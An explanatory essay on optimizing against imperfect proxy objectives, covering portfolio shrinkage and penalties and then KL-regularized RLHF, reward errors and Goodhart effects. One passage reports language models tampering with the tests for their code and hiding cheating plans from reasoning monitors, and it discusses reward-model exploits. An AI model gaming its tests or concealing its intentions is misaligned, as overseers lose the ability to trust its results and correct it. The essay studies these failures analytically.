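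Even tight limits can leave a noticeable loss when there are many choices. Ceria and Stubbs simulated an investor who had to keep each holding within three percentage points of a benchmark. When he optimized using estimated returns, his portfolios' true expected returns were still far below the best possible under the same limits.

The derivation also measures R from the true optimum, whose location nobody knows. Designers instead set limits around something familiar, such as last month's budget. Suppose the familiar choice is three units from the optimum and the limit is one unit. Even an optimizer with a perfect objective ends up two units short. This loses ½ × 1 × 2² = 2 points in a direction with curvature 1, but only 0.02 in a direction with curvature 0.01. Designers who know which directions are flat can therefore set tight limits there and loose ones elsewhere without losing much.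 Using the same limit in every direction is likely to be too loose for the flat directions or too tight for the sharply curved ones.

Another way to narrow the action set is to remove options before optimizing. *Optimal Diversification with Parameter Uncertainty* (Vanderveken, Lassance and Vrins, 2024) tested this on portfolios and found that those restricted to fewer assets did substantially better than unrestricted ones.

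All these protections weaken if the optimizer becomes more capable and its action set grows. In a direction where the limit binds, the loss is λR²/2, so multiplying R by ten multiplies the loss by a hundred. In the flattest direction of the random objective, a slope error of 0.001 causes a loss of a ten-millionth of a unit at R = 1, 0.001 units at R = 100 and 2.5 units at R = 5,000. The most harmful curvature, g/R, also falls as R rises, so flat directions that people could safely ignore in a weak system can become the most dangerous ones in a stronger system. With a slope error of 0.1, raising R from 1 to 10 lowers the most harmful curvature from 0.1 to 0.01 and raises the largest possible loss from 0.05 to 0.5.

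New abilities can also add directions. If the budgeting app gains access to the household's bank account, it may be able to take out loans or cancel insurance, and the old caps on restaurant and takeaway spending don't restrict either action.

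## Penalties, shrinkage and trust regions

A penalty lowers the optimizer's score for any move away from a reference point, such as last month's budget, and lowers it more for larger moves, whereas a limit has no effect until the optimizer reaches it. A penalty can also cover actions that nobody thought to limit, such as taking out a loan, as long as the measure of distance includes them.

### A quadratic penalty

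The usual charge is ½μ times the squared distance from the reference point, where μ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the reference point lies b from the true optimum. The charge is then ½μ(δ − b)², and the optimizer stops where

−λδ + g − μ(δ − b) = 0

which gives

δ = (g + μb)/(λ + μ)

With μ = 0, this is the familiar shift g/λ. As μ grows, δ approaches b, and the optimizer stays at the reference point.

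Suppose the household spent about $134 on restaurants and $120 on takeaway last month. That is one unit from its true optimum along each eigenvector, so b = 1 in both directions. The slope error g is still 0.1 in both.

| Direction | Curvature λ | Loss without a penalty | Loss from repeating last month's budget | Shift with μ = 0.09 | Loss with μ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.015 |
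| Flat | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1.9 | 0.018 |
| Total | | 0.505 | 0.505 | | 0.033 |

The app now recommends about $135 for restaurants and $108 for takeaway, instead of $191 and $50. This compromise loses 0.033 points, compared with 0.505 for either following the unpenalized app or ignoring it.

The compromise works because the penalty adds μ to the curvature in every direction. This multiplies the curvature by ten in the flat direction but raises it by only 9% in the stiff one, so the condition number falls from 100 to about 11. However flat a direction is, the optimizer shifts by at most 1/μ (about 11) times the slope error, plus whatever the pull towards the reference point adds. That pull also acts in directions that needed no protection, and in the stiff direction it raises the loss from 0.005 to 0.015.

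The most harmful curvature was g/R with a hard limit, but with a penalty it is λ = μ, where the loss is (g + μb)²/(8μ), or about 0.05 in this example. Setting μ = g/b minimizes this worst-case loss, at gb/2. A designer who doesn't know the curvature can therefore still bound the damage in each direction, but needs to know the ratio of the slope error g to the distance b.

### How strong the penalty should be

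In the example, the slope error and the pull push the household the same way. If last month's budget had been one unit off in the opposite direction along each eigenvector, they would have almost canceled, and the total loss would have been about 0.0001. Nobody can count on that. If the two are equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs, the average loss in one direction is

½λ(g² + μ²b²)/(λ + μ)²

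which is smallest at μ = g²/(λb²). A large slope error calls for a strong penalty, and a distant reference point calls for a weak one. For the household, the best strength is 1 in the flat direction and 0.01 in the stiff one. If the designer has to use one strength for both, the best compromise is 0.1.

The table gives the average total loss over both directions for other slope errors and distances.

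| Slope error g | Distance b | Best single μ | Loss without a penalty | Loss with μ = 0.1 | Loss with the best μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.07 | 50.5 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.0051 | 0.0083 | 0.0026 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.505 | 0.83 | 0.26 |

In the last two rows, a penalty about ten times too strong does more harm than no penalty. To avoid this mistake, a designer has to know roughly how wrong the proxy is and how far the reference point is from the true optimum. Both may be unknown, and a designer who knew exactly where the true optimum was wouldn't need a proxy.

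The best penalty strength also depends on how the errors are spread across directions. If the slope error g is proportional to √λ, as it is for a correct model fitted to data, then g²/λ is the same in every direction, and one strength is best for all of them provided b is also the same. If g is instead the same in every direction, flat directions need a stronger penalty than stiff ones, so no single strength is best for all of them.

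### Priors, trust regions, truncation and worst cases

The formula for δ is a weighted average of the proxy's peak, s = g/λ, and the reference point, b. With the best μ, the weight on the reference point is s²/(s² + b²). A Bayesian statistician would get the same answer by assuming that the true optimum is normally distributed around the reference point with standard deviation b, and treating the proxy's peak as a measurement of it with standard error s. The penalty is strong if she trusts her prior more than the measurement. In finance, the Black-Litterman model similarly combines market data with an investor's views. The textbook chapter *Prior information* groups this model with shrinkage as a way to add outside knowledge to an estimate.

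A trust region lets the optimizer move freely, but only within a radius R of the reference point. When the limit binds, the result is the same as with a penalty whose strength depends on R. For the household, a radius of 1.22 units has the same effect as μ = 0.09. The two methods respond differently when the proxy changes. If the slope errors grew from 0.1 to 1, the penalized app would shift by 10.9 units in the flat direction, while the trust region would stop it at 2.2. But the trust region would also stop it if the proxy were steep because a large improvement really was available. *Improved Tracking-Error Management for Active and Passive Investing* (De Nard, Ledoit and Wolf, 2025) describes both forms in fund management, where some managers subtract a penalty for departing from a benchmark index and others cap the departure.

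Truncation treats directions with small eigenvalues as pure noise. In effect, it sets an infinite penalty on moving in those directions, so the optimizer stays at the reference point, and no penalty in the others, where the optimizer follows the proxy. Zhao, Chakrabarti and Muthuraman, in *Portfolio Construction by Mitigating Error Amplification*, show why this appeals to investors. They simulated ten years of monthly returns on 96 stock portfolios and minimized risk using only the poorly estimated directions. The resulting portfolio's true variance was at least 20 times its estimated variance. Leaving those directions out gave a much better portfolio than the standard method, but they argue that a poorly estimated direction can still be important. Their final method therefore keeps all directions and adds a constant only to the small eigenvalues.

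Robust optimization starts from a set of errors that the designer considers possible and picks the option with the largest worst-case improvement over the reference point. Suppose the slope error along each eigenvector could be as large as κ. The worst case then subtracts κ|δ − b| from the improvement the proxy predicts along that eigenvector. Unlike a quadratic penalty, this penalty is as steep at the first small step as at later ones, so the optimizer doesn't move along an eigenvector unless the proxy's slope at the reference point exceeds κ. With κ = 0.1, the household keeps last month's position in the flat direction, where the slope is 0.09. In the stiff direction the slope is 0.9, so it moves to within 0.2 units of the optimum. If the true error is in the set, the result can't be worse than the reference point, because staying there was always an option.

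| Method | Stiff shift | Flat shift | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.1 | 10 | 0.505 |
| Penalty of 0.09, or trust region of radius 1.22 | 0.17 | 1.9 | 0.033 |
| Worst case over slope errors up to 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Penalty of 0.09 in the flat direction only | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.023 |
| Truncation of the flat direction | 0.1 | 1 | 0.010 |

Truncation performs best here because last month's budget happened to be close to the optimum in the flat direction. If it had been 10 units away, truncation would have lost 0.505 points, the same as with no protection.

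Cornuéjols and colleagues tested worst-case optimization on simulated returns modeled on US industries, with no short sales. The ordinary optimizer's portfolio had a lower expected return than the best possible one. With the best settings, worst-case optimization closed an average of 6.1% of this gap when expected returns stayed constant and 8% when they changed over time. The researchers chose these settings by searching over the same simulations, so an investor would probably do somewhat worse.

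The shape of the error set affected the results. On monthly data with the loosest risk limit, allowing for larger errors in the least volatile assets narrowed the gap by 3.6%. Allowing for larger errors in more volatile assets widened it by 7.1%, even though their average returns are less reliable. Cornuéjols and colleagues explain that assets with low volatility also tended to have low returns, so a penalty on holding them improved the portfolio. The error set that worked best was therefore more useful as a prior belief about which assets were good than as a description of the errors.

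### Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage

The weight s²/(s² + b²) also appears in the best-known remedy for ill-conditioned covariance matrices. An investor who estimated the covariances of 500 uncorrelated assets from 1,000 observations got eigenvalues from 0.086 to 2.91, although the true ones were all 1. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, prove that in general the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix S are more spread out than the true ones, and that the excess spread equals the expected squared error of S. On average, the largest eigenvalues are too high and the smallest are too low.

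Their estimator replaces S with

w × mI + (1 − w) × S

where m is the assets' average variance and I is the identity matrix. The target mI describes assets that are uncorrelated and equally risky. The best weight w is again s²/(s² + b²), but s² is now the expected squared error of S and b² is the squared distance between the target and the true matrix. This weight reduces the expected squared error by the fraction w, so an investor gains most from shrinkage when S is least accurate.

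Shrinkage changes each eigenvalue l to wm + (1 − w)l. With m = 1 and w = ½, an eigenvalue of 0.086 rises to 0.54 and one of 2.91 falls to 1.96, which reduces the condition number from 34 to 3.6. Apart from a change of scale, this adds a constant to every eigenvalue, just as a penalty on the sum of the squared portfolio weights does. If the weights must add up to 100%, that sum is smallest when they are all equal, so shrinkage moves the portfolio towards an equal split.

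The best estimate has eigenvalues even less spread out than the true ones, because the sample covariance matrix S also has the wrong eigenvectors. A direction that looks almost riskless in the data is a mixture of a low-risk direction and riskier ones. Ledoit and Wolf advise statisticians who know their eigenvectors are wrong not to take a strong stance on extreme eigenvalues.

The formula for w depends on the unknown true covariance matrix, but we can estimate w from the data. The variation in returns from one period to the next gives an estimate of s². The squared distance between S and the target is s² + b² on average, so subtracting the estimate of s² leaves an estimate of b². Ledoit and Wolf prove that using the estimated weight makes no difference in the limit as the numbers of assets and observations grow together. In their simulations, 20 of each were enough for the theory to hold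 well.

The designer of a welfare function is usually in a weaker position. Repeating surveys would reveal random errors in people's answers in the same way, but it would not reveal something that every survey leaves out.

### Tests on stock portfolios

In *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix*, Ledoit and Wolf (2003) tested a version of shrinkage whose target gives every pair of stocks the same correlation. They simulated a fund manager who tries to beat an index of large US stocks by three percentage points a year, without short sales or holdings above 10%. Each month from 1983 to 2002, the manager estimated the covariances from the previous 60 months. The table shows the information ratio, which is the return above the index divided by that return's standard deviation.

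| Stocks in the index | Sample covariance matrix | Shrunk matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Most of the improvement came from lower risk. With 500 stocks, shrinkage slightly lowered the manager's average return above the index, but it cut the standard deviation of that return from 8.5% to 5.8%. Shrinkage also reduced trading. These gains were in addition to any from the ban on short sales, which Jagannathan and Ma showed itself works like shrinkage.

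Ledoit and Wolf made the manager's return forecasts by adding noise to the returns that later occurred. Both versions used the same forecasts, so the comparison is fair, but the ratios don't show what a real manager would earn.

The 2025 tests by De Nard and colleagues avoid this problem because they need no return forecasts. One task was to track an index of 1,000 US stocks while holding only the largest 100, 500 or 800. The researchers estimated the covariances from 1,260 days of returns. They measured the tracking error from 1983 to 2022, defined as the standard deviation of the difference between the portfolio's return and the index's. They also tested nonlinear shrinkage, which adjusts each eigenvalue by a different amount. Their version, from Ledoit and Wolf's *Quadratic Shrinkage for Large Covariance Matrices*, keeps the sample eigenvectors and shrinks the inverses of the eigenvalues.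 The table gives tracking errors in percent a year.

| Stocks held | Short sales | Sample matrix | Linear shrinkage | Nonlinear shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Allowed | 1.92 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| 500 | Allowed | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 800 | Allowed | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 800 | Banned | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Shrinkage makes little difference with 100 stocks, when there are more than twelve days of data per stock. With 800 stocks and short sales allowed, linear shrinkage cuts the tracking error by 43% and nonlinear shrinkage cuts it by more than half. The last two rows also show that banning short sales reduces the tracking error of the sample matrix from 0.23 to 0.19. But it raises that of nonlinear shrinkage from 0.10 to 0.17, because the ban mainly blocks good trades once shrinkage has removed most of the error.

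The sample matrix also led managers to underestimate tracking error. With 800 stocks and short sales allowed, the tracking error it predicted was on average only 39% of the actual tracking error, compared with 82% with nonlinear shrinkage.

### Cleaning eigenvalues with random-matrix theory

Ledoit and Wolf's linear formula moves every eigenvalue towards the average by the same proportion. Physicists who study markets treat eigenvalues differently depending on where they fall relative to the band that the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts for pure noise. An eigenvalue inside the band may be noise, and one well above it probably isn't. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), a noise band plus a few outliers that reflect market trends fits a range of financial data well.

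Eigenvalue clipping replaces the eigenvalues in the band with their average and keeps the outliers. Rotationally invariant estimators instead apply a smooth formula to each eigenvalue, based on the ratio of assets to observations and the distribution of the sample eigenvalues. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) describes clipping as the cruder of the two.

Clipping relies on placing the edge of the band correctly. Frahm and Jaekel (2018), in *Random Matrix Theory and Robust Covariance Matrix Estimation for Financial Data*, simulated 1,000 observations of 500 uncorrelated variables whose extreme values tend to occur together, as they do in market crashes. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the band should have ended at 2.91, but 24 eigenvalues lay above it, the largest at 10.33. An investor using clipping would have treated 24 directions of noise as real. The law held once they used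 an estimator that keeps only the direction of each observation.

None of these methods corrects the eigenvectors. *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks* (2025) explains that an eigenvector can be estimated well from data only if its eigenvalue is far from the others, which is mostly true of the largest. The small eigenvalues lie close together, so their estimated eigenvectors are mixtures of the true ones in almost arbitrary proportions. A risk-minimizing optimizer takes its largest positions along these estimated eigenvectors.

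Valeyre (2026), in *Cleaning correlation matrices with external information*, uses outside knowledge to improve the eigenvectors. He applied the method to 47 futures contracts, which he sorted into stock indexes, bonds and currencies. The leading eigenvectors have to be combinations of one portfolio from each group, and a single value replaces all the other eigenvalues. This reduces 1,081 separate correlations to 50 parameters. He then built portfolios that depend only on the contracts' volatilities and correlations. These were the annual Sharpe ratios from 1993 to 2018, before trading costs:

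| Data used | Sample matrix | Rotationally invariant estimator | Valeyre's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 weeks | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| About 20 weeks | n/a | 0.93 | 1.05 |

Each ratio has a statistical error of about 0.2, so the ranking is only suggestive. But cleaning should matter more when data are scarce, and another recent test supports this. In *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, Rice (2026) minimized the risk of portfolios of 49 US industries using daily returns from 1990 to 2026, and found that cleaning helped a lot when the estimation period was short.

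The benefit of shrinkage may disappear when short sales are banned. *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization* cites earlier studies in which the sample matrix often did about as well as cleaned ones under such a ban. De Nard and colleagues' results fit this pattern better than Ledoit and Wolf's from 2003, in which shrinkage helped considerably despite the ban. The 2003 results may differ because that test had only 60 observations for up to 500 stocks.

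### Where these methods fail

Every method in this family needs a good reference point, and one that suits one problem can be wrong for another. Ledoit and Wolf warn against assuming equal correlations for a mixture of stocks and bonds, and Valeyre notes that his method erases any real structure that his groups don't describe.

A penalty can also measure distance in the wrong units. If the budgeting app measures the flat direction in hundreds of dollars instead of tens, a penalty of 0.09 per squared unit becomes a hundred times weaker in that direction. The shift falls only from 10 to 9.3, and the loss from 0.5 to 0.43. In these units the household's curvature is the same in both directions, so the penalty is proportional to H and leaves the condition number unchanged. To reduce the flat shift to 1.9, the app would need a penalty of 9 per squared unit, which would raise the loss in the stiff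 direction from 0.005 to 0.41.

*Portfolio optimization in the presence of estimation errors* (Cornuéjols, Elçi and Köppe, 2022) describes a case where such a penalty has no effect. The investor maximizes expected return up to a limit on variance, and guards against forecast errors with an error set proportional to the covariance matrix. The penalty for possible errors is then proportional to the portfolio's standard deviation. All portfolios at the risk limit have the same standard deviation and therefore the same penalty, so the investor picks the same portfolio as he would without it. For language models, the KL penalty measures distance between probability distributions, which raises the same question of whether the penalty is largest for the changes that matter.

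Being far from the optimum in a flat direction can also lose real value. With a curvature of 0.01, being one unit away loses only 0.005 points, but being 20 units away loses 2. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, true risk was lowest when the size of the weights was limited to only about half that of the best portfolio's weights, so this limit ruled out the best portfolio. An investor with better data would want a looser limit.

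Small eigenvalues can carry information. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares random matrices with the weight matrices of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The smallest singular values of the weight matrices differ from the random pattern as clearly as the largest do, and their directions overlap with important directions in the data, so truncating them would delete part of what the network had learned.

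Finally, a penalty no longer limits the total shift if the reference point moves with the optimizer. Suppose the app resets its reference point every month to the budget it has just recommended. In the flat direction, the budget then moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward the proxy's peak at 10 units each month. The shift is 1.9 after one month, 7.5 after a year and 9.3 after two years, and over that time the loss in that direction rises from 0.018 to 0.43. The app never moves more than about $6 from takeaway to restaurants in a single month, so the household may never notice a change worth questioning. A trust region that moves in the same way is no safer. With a radius of 1.22, the app reaches the proxy's peak in eight months.

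Keeping the original budget as the reference point prevents this drift, but that budget becomes a worse guide as prices and tastes change. A designer can instead reset the reference point only after checking the new budget against something other than the proxy, such as by asking the household whether it is better off. The comparison has to be with the original budget, because in flat directions the household would hardly notice the difference between one month and the next.

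## Reward errors and penalties in the training of language models

Training a language model selects a *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, rather than a single option like a household's budget. Developers often train this policy by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model first learns from people's comparisons of responses. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this step. The reward model is the proxy objective, and its mistakes about individual responses are value errors.

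### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives response y, and π₀(y) the probability under the reference policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If r(y) is the reward for response y, the algorithm maximizes

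Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise this total. That requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every response, so

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one has a reward 0.2 higher. The higher-reward response becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other with β = 0.1, and almost 500 million times as likely with β = 0.01.

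Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so all the curvature in the objective comes from the penalty. Let π* be the policy that maximizes the objective under the true reward. Solving the formula above for r and substituting it into the objective shows that any other policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(π‖π*).

### How a reward error changes the policy

Suppose the reward model returns r + e instead of r. Its best policy, π̂, is π* reweighted by exp(e/β), so for small errors

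log π̂(y) − log π*(y) ≈ (e(y) − ē)/β

where ē is the average error under π*, so a constant error again changes nothing. The loss in the penalized objective is

β KL(π̂‖π*) ≈ Var(e)/(2β)

with the variance also taken under π*. These are the formulas g/λ and g²/(2λ) with β in place of the curvature λ. The loss is ½β times the average squared change in log-probability, whichever responses change. Measured in these units, the penalized objective is perfectly conditioned.

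If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 and β is 0.1, a typical log-probability shifts by 0.5. A response that the reward model overrates by 0.05 becomes about 65% more likely, and the loss is 0.0125.

At β = 0.01, the formulas predict shifts of 5 and a loss of 0.125. That loss is impossible if every error is either +0.05 or −0.05, because the loss cannot exceed the general bound of 2ε = 0.1. The table gives the exact loss when the two errors are equally common under π*.

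| β | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.0111 |
| 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.0069 |

With the weaker penalty, the policy already puts almost all its probability on the overrated half of the responses, so little is left to shift.

The approximation can also be far too low. Suppose the reward model is right about every response except one, which has a probability of one in a million under π* and whose reward it overestimates by 0.5. At β = 0.01, the predicted loss is about 0.00001. But the error multiplies the odds of that response by exp(50), so the trained model gives it almost every time, and the actual loss is 0.14.

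The KL penalty also depends only on how much the probabilities of responses change, not on what the responses do. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy and does 100 units of harm, which the reward model's score leaves out. If that score is 0.69 above average and β = 0.1, training makes the response about a thousand times as likely. The expected harm rises by about 0.1 units, while the penalty is only about 0.0006 units.

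### How fast the loss falls with more data

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that for errors of any size, the loss in the penalized objective is at most 1/β times the average squared error under some policy between π* and π̂. For small errors with a mean of zero, this bound is twice the value derived above.

The squared error of a fitted reward model falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of ratings, so the loss falls like 1/(βn). Reaching a loss of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/(βε) ratings. Earlier analyses ignored the curvature that the penalty provides and arrived at 1/ε². With β = 0.1 and a target loss of 0.001, the requirement drops from a million ratings to 10,000, leaving out constants and a factor for the complexity of the reward model. Zhao and colleagues also construct problems in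 which no algorithm can improve on the 1/(βε) rate.

The faster rate requires the reference policy to produce varied enough responses. Zhao and colleagues measure this with a coefficient D², which is large if two candidate reward functions can give nearly the same scores to typical reference responses but very different scores to some other response. Any objective learned from data carries this risk when people use it in new situations. The method collects ratings in two stages, first on responses from the reference policy and then on responses from a partly trained one. The first stage needs on the order of D²/β² ratings, so reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies that number by a hundred.

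*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) extends the theory to a penalty that averages the KL divergences from several reference models. The best policy again multiplies a reference policy by exp(r/β), but the reference is now a weighted geometric mean of the individual models. If two equally weighted models give a response probabilities of 0.4 and 0.001, the combined value is 0.02 before rescaling. The best policy gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under at least one of the models.

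The paper proves the same 1/n rate for the penalized objective, but only 1/√n for the true reward alone. The difference follows from the shift formula. The policy π* maximizes the penalized objective, so a small error reduces that objective only in proportion to the error's square. But π* doesn't maximize the true reward, which would be higher with a weaker penalty. To first order, the true reward therefore changes by Cov(r, e)/β, in direct proportion to the error.

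Suppose that under π*, the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error has a standard deviation of 0.05, and their correlation is −0.5. With β = 0.1, the average true reward falls by 0.025, twice the loss in the penalized objective. If the correlation were positive, the average true reward would rise, because the trained model would move further from the reference policy, toward outputs with higher true reward.

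Both papers assume bounded rewards, and their constants are too large to predict actual losses. The bound in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* contains the factor 128e⁴ᴿ, where R is the largest possible reward. Even with R = 1, β = 0.1, ideal coverage and a modest value of 10 for the complexity term, guaranteeing a loss below 0.01 would take about 70 million comparisons.

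### Jumps between tied responses

Without a penalty, the objective is linear in the probabilities, so its maximum lies at a corner of the action set, where the model always gives the same response. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines what happens at such corners when the reward changes slightly. If no reward changes by more than ε, the best achievable value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on later rewards.

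An arbitrarily small change in the reward can cause a large change in the best policy. When several actions tie for the highest reward, such a change can make one of them strictly better, and the best policy then always chooses it. If the model had been splitting its probability equally among m tied actions, a share of (m − 1)/m moves to that action. With ten tied actions, that is 90% of the probability.

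When two actions earn almost the same reward, a small change in the reward can switch which one a model learns to take. The switch is harmless if the actions really are equally good, but it can do harm if the reward leaves something out. For example, a reward for correct final answers gives the same score to a sound argument and a made-up justification, so a tiny bonus for something unrelated can determine which one the model learns to produce. Developers can also use this sensitivity deliberately. Xu cites work by Aggarwal and Welleck in which a model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.0003 points for each token (a word or part of a word) above or below a requested length. The model learned to write reasoning of roughly the requested length and still solved the problems.

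Entropy regularization prevents small reward changes from causing jumps in the policy. It adds α times the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness, to the objective, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Xu proves that a reward change of at most ε then shifts at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)) of the probability. Suppose two responses tie and the reward for one of them rises by 0.001. Without regularization, its probability can jump from 50% to 100%, but with α = 0.1 and a single decision, it rises only to 50.25%.

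An entropy bonus makes the model choose worse actions some of the time. If one token out of 50,000 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, the best policy with a bonus weight of α = 0.1 picks the right token only 31% of the time. A KL penalty towards a competent reference model mostly avoids this, because the reference model already gives nonsense very little probability.

Even a policy that varies continuously with the reward can change quickly. With a discount factor of 0.99, Xu's bound allows a reward change of 0.001 to shift half of the policy's probability.

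Xu also tested the theory by training versions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters, on three kinds of prompt, each with its own reward model: safety, human values and general requests. Two versions were trained on the same prompts in the same proportions, with only the safety reward model slightly modified between them. They performed substantially differently on a range of safety and human-values tests unlike the training data. A third version used the first one's reward models but was trained without about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. It also performed very differently from the first.

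These results fit the theory but don't establish a jump in behavior. Xu calls the change to the reward model slight but doesn't give its size in units of reward, so we can't calculate how much the behavior changed per unit of error. Xu also acknowledges that random noise in training makes runs diverge. A convincing test would compare the differences Xu found with those between repeated runs on identical rewards.

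For the rest of the evidence, Xu reinterprets experiments by other researchers. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to tamper with the tests for their code when the grader couldn't detect tampering, and attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80%. When researchers penalized models whose written reasoning revealed plans to cheat, the models learned to hide the plans and still cheated. In another, training a 7-billion-parameter model to reason raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 14% to 28%, but the share of answers that obeyed every instruction about form fell from 16% to 10%. In a third, human evaluators rated a model 9.4 points higher after RLHF, although its real performance had dropped by 1.8 points.

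Xu presents these behaviors as rational responses to incomplete rewards, which seems right, but they are weak evidence that tiny errors cause large changes. When a grader gives full marks to code with doctored tests, its error is as large as the entire reward. Such cases fit the theory of jumps no better than they fit Wentworth's view that serious damage requires a large error somewhere.

### Heavy-tailed errors

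*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that no KL penalty, however strong, protects against every reward error. The exception is a reward with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential function. With such a reward, for any target score and any positive limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

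Such a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time but occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. The table shows two examples. The probability that a response from the reference policy scores above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case. Responses from the new policy score above t more often.

| Tail | Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
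|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Heavy | 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.002 |
| Light | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| Light | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 10 |

With a heavy-tailed reward, the policy can get the same gain at a smaller and smaller KL divergence by giving more extreme responses less often, whereas with a light tail the gain always requires about the same divergence. The best policy is normally found by dividing π₀ exp(r/β) by its sum to get probabilities. For a heavy-tailed reward that sum is infinite whatever β is, so no best policy exists and the shift formula does not apply.

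If the heavy tail comes from the errors and true quality has a light tail, these policies earn unlimited proxy reward but are no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

It is essential that the reward model's errors be independent of quality. In one example, quality is a standard normal variable. The reward model makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on responses of quality between −1 and 1, and no errors on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but selecting only the very highest scores yields responses with a quality below 1 and a large positive error.

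To see whether reward scores have light or heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normal, so the tail was light. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. They then used an algorithm to search for inputs with extreme scores. If a language model produced the highest-scoring of these inputs 1% of the time, the KL divergence would increase by more than 13 and the average score by only about 0.02.

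These reward models therefore didn't seem open to the attack. But light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors and quality are probably not independent in practice, which is how they explain why true quality fell under strong optimization in earlier experiments even though reward models have light tails.

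The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. If a policy already earns a huge score from rare exploits, making those exploits more extreme can then raise its score more than improving its ordinary responses would.

A bounded reward can't have a heavy tail, so capping the reward removes this problem. But capping can create another problem if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a catastrophic one if both reached the cap.

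### Errors among the best responses

Later work shows that bounded rewards are vulnerable too, if the errors fall among the highest-scoring responses. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the quality of a response by its rank among the reference model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They derive a formula for the average true quality after training with a KL penalty on a reward model that shuffles these ranks. The table below gives values from this formula. The KL divergence depends only on β, so every reward model in a column moves the policy equally far.

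| Responses that the reward model ranks backwards | Quality at β = 0.1 | Quality at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Worst 10% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Best 10% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| All except the best 10% | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.01 |

At β = 0.01, a reward model that is accurate only on the best tenth of responses does as well as a perfect one, while one that is wrong only on that tenth loses most of the benefit of the weaker penalty. The approximate loss, Var(e)/(2β), also depends mainly on errors in highly rated responses, because it uses the variance under π*, which concentrates on those responses. A reward model's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how much loss its errors cause.

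The best responses are rare in the reference model's output, so Zhang and colleagues took examples from stronger models. A language model compared pairs of these examples and wrote a rubric, or weighted list of grading criteria, for each prompt. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on grades from the rubrics and counted how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a stronger version of the same model. On medical prompts, it won 21.7% of comparisons with rubrics based on the prompt alone, 22.4% with rubrics written after one comparison of good responses, 26.5% after one comparison of excellent responses, and 34.4% after four comparisons of varied excellent responses.

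The same language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The researchers chose this design so that training and evaluation would follow the same preferences, but it could also exaggerate the gains. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, the first of these methods scored 0.30 and the last scored 0.35.

### Flat rewards and flat maxima

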